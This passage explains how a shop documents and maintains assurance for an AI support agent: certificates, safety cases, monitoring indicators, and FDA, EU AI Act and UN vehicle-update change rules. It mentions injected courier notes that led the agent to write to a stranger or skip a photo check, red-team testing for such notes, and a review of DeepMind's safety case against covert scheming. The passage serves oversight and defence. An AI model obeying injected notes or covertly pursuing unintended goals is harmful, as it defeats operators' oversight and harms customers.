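Finally, someone has to decide when an agent may continue after a blocked action. Auto mode gives the agent a reason for the refusal and lets it try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user. This suits a programmer's agent that has only done more than it was asked. In the shop's case, a note that made the agent write to a stranger is still in the text the model reads, so the model reads the same instruction on its next attempt. The monitor should keep the agent out of that conversation until an employee has read the note. When auto mode runs with no user present, it ends the process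 after repeated refusals, which is safe only if the work can stop at that point without harm.

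## Writing down what was certified and when it expires

Some of the shop's findings about its support agent will stay valid longer than others. The limit on single refunds will hold until somebody changes the refund code, but a test score may be out of date after the next edit to a help page. A *certificate* is a written statement of what a review established, for which version and under which conditions. Most of its readers weren't at the review, such as an employee who wants to switch to a new model next spring and has to find out which of the old findings would still hold.

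### What a certificate contains

If the reviewer had written only "reviewed and found safe", the employee couldn't have told which model the reviewer tested, whether "safe" covered refunds as well as rude replies, or whether anyone had thought about notes to the courier. The "SAFE" rating that AIR's landing-page skill received in April was better, since it had a date and some reasons, but it presented the linked domain's ownership as a fact when nobody seems to have checked it. A more useful entry would have been: "On 23 April, the linked page contained setup instructions for Stitch. We have not checked who owns the domain, and this finding doesn't cover later versions of the page."

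A usable certificate contains:

- the exact versions, with hashes for the code, prompt and tool definitions, and the provider's name for the model snapshot;
- the inventory of external inputs, including those the reviewer couldn't see inside;
- each claim, with its form (universal, conditional or rate) and the evidence for it;
- the assumptions about external state that each claim needs;
- the person who watches each assumption, and how;
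- the events that end each claim's validity, and a final date in case nobody notices such an event.

People easily forget the fifth item, because an assumption seems to need no work once it is written down. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models requires them to assign responsibilities of this kind, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A shop doesn't need four people for this, but whoever watches the refund limit needs access to the payment records, and preferably isn't the manager who wants a shorter refund queue.

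### The support agent's certificate

This certificate covers the version of the agent that can e-mail only its own customers. The $200 limits apply to refunds that staff have not approved.

| Claim | Form | Method | Assumption or condition | Who watches it | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no single refund above $200 | Universal | Range analysis of the refund code | All the agent's refunds go through this code | Accounts staff, who compare the payment service's records with the refund log daily | A change to the refund code, or a new way to pay |
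| The agent's refunds on one order total at most $200 | Conditional | Code review of the monitor, and tests with simultaneous refunds | The payment service reports failed refunds correctly | Accounts staff, using the same records | A mismatch in the records, or a change to the monitor |
| Each e-mail request has one recipient, the confirmed address of the signed-in account | Universal | Code review and taint analysis | Sign-in and address confirmation work, and only this code has the e-mail password | The security engineer | A new e-mail tool, a change to sign-in, or a leaked password |
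| The model receives only help pages that an editor approved | Universal | Code review of the hash check, and a test with an altered page | Only editors can use the signing key | The head of support | A change to the check, or a lost key |
| The agent breaks a written service rule in at most 0.5% of conversations | Rate, with 95% confidence | 600 random test conversations without a failure | Conversations resemble October's | The service manager, who reads 1,000 conversations a month | A new prompt or model, a help page that skipped the staged release, 10 failures in a monthly sample, or 1 June |
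| Two testers found no courier note that made the agent skip the photograph | Record of a search | 2,000 attempts in one week, some with an automated attacker | None, because the claim is only about the past | The security engineer, who follows reports of new attacks | A new prompt or model, a published attack on this model, or 1 March |

The certificate should also list what nobody established. Here, the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent's e-mails are accurate or how the agent would respond to a kind of attack the testers didn't try.

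Because each claim has its own triggers, one change rarely makes them all lapse. If the provider retires the model snapshot, only the last two claims lapse, because the proofs of the first four hold whatever the model returns. If the shop adds a second e-mail tool, only the claim about recipients lapses.

The trigger for help pages is a compromise. With 30 people editing them, a claim that lapsed at every edit would seldom last a week. The shop agrees in advance that the claim stays valid after any edit that passes the test conversations and the staged release. Each edit still weakens the evidence a little, because 20 small edits could together change the agent's behaviour without any one of them failing a test. The claim expires on 1 June at the latest, which limits the problem because the shop must then draw a new random sample.

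The certificate also has to state what the shop will do between a trigger and the new review. If a refund claim lapses, staff can set `max_refund` to $0 and handle refunds themselves. The shop can automate part of this by having the program compare its files with the hashes in the certificate at startup and refuse to run if they differ.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* explains why the six claims in the table should be enough for anyone to put the agent to work, which the table alone does not show. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which a *claim* is a statement that is true or false, *evidence* is something like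 a test result or a proof, and an *argument* connects the two.

The shop's top claim might be that a dishonest customer can't get more than $200 out of the agent on one order. The argument would be that money leaves only through refunds, and the evidence would be the first two rows of the certificate. A critical reader then looks for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might fail. One is that the agent could promise a customer $500 by e-mail, and the shop might have to honour it. The certificate doesn't cover promises, so the shop has to narrow the top claim or find more evidence.

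*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers worked on it about one day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found it lacked several of the items a certificate needs. It didn't make clear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, or for what.

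The reviewers also asked how long the argument would stay valid. It relied partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation, and they pointed out that developers work to improve such abilities because they make a product more useful. They recommended that a safety case specify which observed behaviour would make it invalid. One of their counterexamples was the CrowdStrike outage, which caused enormous damage without any stealth. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

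### Keeping a safety case current

An organisation can connect the argument to live measurements so that it finds out when a claim stops being true. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for the most capable AI models, under the name *dynamic safety cases*. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, each claim has *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements from the running system, and a partly automated process revises the argument when the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

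The shop's monthly sample is a simple indicator of this kind. The certificate allows failures in 0.5% of conversations, so a sample of 1,000 should contain at most about 5 on average. The shop has set the alarm at 10:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in the sample | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |
| 2% | 20 | over 99% |

If the agent is just within its limit, the shop gets a false alarm roughly once in two and a half years. If the failure rate doubles to 1%, the shop has about a 90% chance of noticing within three months, by which time around 1,500 conversations have gone wrong. Reading 1,000 conversations a month at two minutes each takes the service manager about 33 hours. Noticing sooner would require a larger sample or software that recognises failures automatically. The software could also reduce the reading time, but it would make errors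 of its own.

*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-related machine learning components, notes that run-time monitors typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, without estimating the probability of failure. It can also be uncertain which conditions the system is in. For the shop, a rise in failures in December might mean that the agent has got worse or just that Christmas returns are harder.

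*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an earlier method, ReASSURE, for limiting the work after a change. ReASSURE identifies the parts of an argument that an update affects and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. The paper also discusses monitors that check whether the assumptions made at design time still hold. This is probably the most useful idea here for a system that fetches content, because the shop can detect a changed tool definition before the agent uses it, whereas it can count failures only after they happen.

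Some organisations already do something similar. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities after deployment, and calls the broader practice "continuous recertification". Such monitoring only detects failures that are frequent enough to count and that somebody recognises, so it can't reveal a weakness to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

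### How regulators approve something that will change

Regulators face the same problem as the shop with its help pages, but on a larger scale. Manufacturers would put off improvements if every change needed a new approval, but an approval would soon mean little if no change did. Three sets of rules address this by settling some changes in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that contain AI. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The EU's AI Act has rules on *substantial modification* of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, including EU members.

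| | FDA change control plans | EU AI Act | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is settled in advance | Specific changes, and how the manufacturer will test them | Changes foreseen in the first conformity assessment | The manufacturer's process for managing updates, for up to three years |
| What forces a new assessment | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | An update that affects characteristics covered by the vehicle's approval |
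| A change only in the system prompt | Probably counts if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Can count, for instance if it unlocks new capabilities | Probably counts if the prompt is in the vehicle and affects an approved function |
| A change only in retrieved content | Unclear | A new source can count, but new documents from a planned source probably don't | Probably doesn't count if the content stays on a server |
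| Do the rules apply in December 2026? | Yes, though a plan is optional | Not yet for high-risk systems | Yes |

The answers about prompts and retrieved content are partly inferences from each regime's general test, because no regulator seems to have settled either question.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an FDA plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays, for example, might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of a marketing application, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance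 on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). This works well when the manufacturer can test each new version before releasing it, but a plan for a device that looks up medical articles while in use would have to cover articles that haven't been written yet.

The AI Act gives providers, the companies that put a system on the market, more freedom to decide what counts as planned. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The article also exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes beforehand and documented them. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, providers can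 therefore choose strategically how broadly to define their first assessment. If they defined it very broadly, few changes would count as unforeseen, and they would rarely have to repeat the assessment.

Schnurr lists changes that might affect compliance, including new external tools, added data sources and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. In one example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how a tool scores job applicants. The system's risks may change even though its code and training data have not, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the adjustment is a substantial modification.

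Another of Schnurr's examples involves a hospital with several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses the first system's risk class to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first company recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the Act probably requires no new assessment. But the second system now receives scores with a different meaning and may miss patients who are getting worse, even though its own files haven't changed. The risk score was external state for the second system's reviewer, and assessing each product separately doesn't catch the problem.

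Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. The paper is independent, but it had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. The periodic check still seems a good idea, for the same reason that the shop's rate claim has a final date.

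The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the original Act's obligations for many high-risk systems. Those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires providers' technical documentation to include a plan for monitoring a system after sale, and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan. The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, so the shop would have to set its own triggers.

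Under UN Regulation 156, an authority first checks that the manufacturer can identify the software in each vehicle, work out what an update will affect, and install it safely. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, and if so, goes back to the authority. The regulation counts changes to configuration parameters as updates, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by changing a setting instead of the code. A speed limit that a car looks up on a server as it drives is harder to classify, because it can change how the car behaves without anyone updating the car.

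### Who answers for a change made by someone else

In the hospital example, each company could reasonably blame the other. Under the AI Act's general rule, whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still give its successor technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

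The main argument for this arrangement is that whoever makes a change knows about it and can test it first. A company that offers a model over the network may have thousands of customers, and Schnurr thinks it may be impossible for the company to monitor everything they do with the model. If the company were responsible for all their changes, it would have good reason to forbid most of them.

The party using a system often can't examine the parts that matter. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models whose owners may update them without notice. If a provider replaces the model behind a hiring tool, the tool's vendor is still responsible for the tool, even though the vendor changed nothing and may not know what is different. The Act requires the provider and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and assistance the vendor needs, but a small vendor has little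 power to negotiate with a large provider. Suppliers of free, open-source components are also exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A separate dispute concerns who counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the answer as unclear in some cases and discusses a threshold of one third of the computing power used in training. A new system prompt or document collection involves no training, so it would never reach such a threshold, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

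Making the modifier responsible seems right when a company deliberately changes a system it has bought. It works badly for external state, because the company responsible for the system may not have made the change or even know about it. Contracts can partly solve this. The shop could ask its model provider to give 60 days' notice before retiring a snapshot, and the e-mail company to give notice of any change to how it handles messages. The shop should still run its own checks to catch changes that a supplier forgets to report or that an intruder makes.
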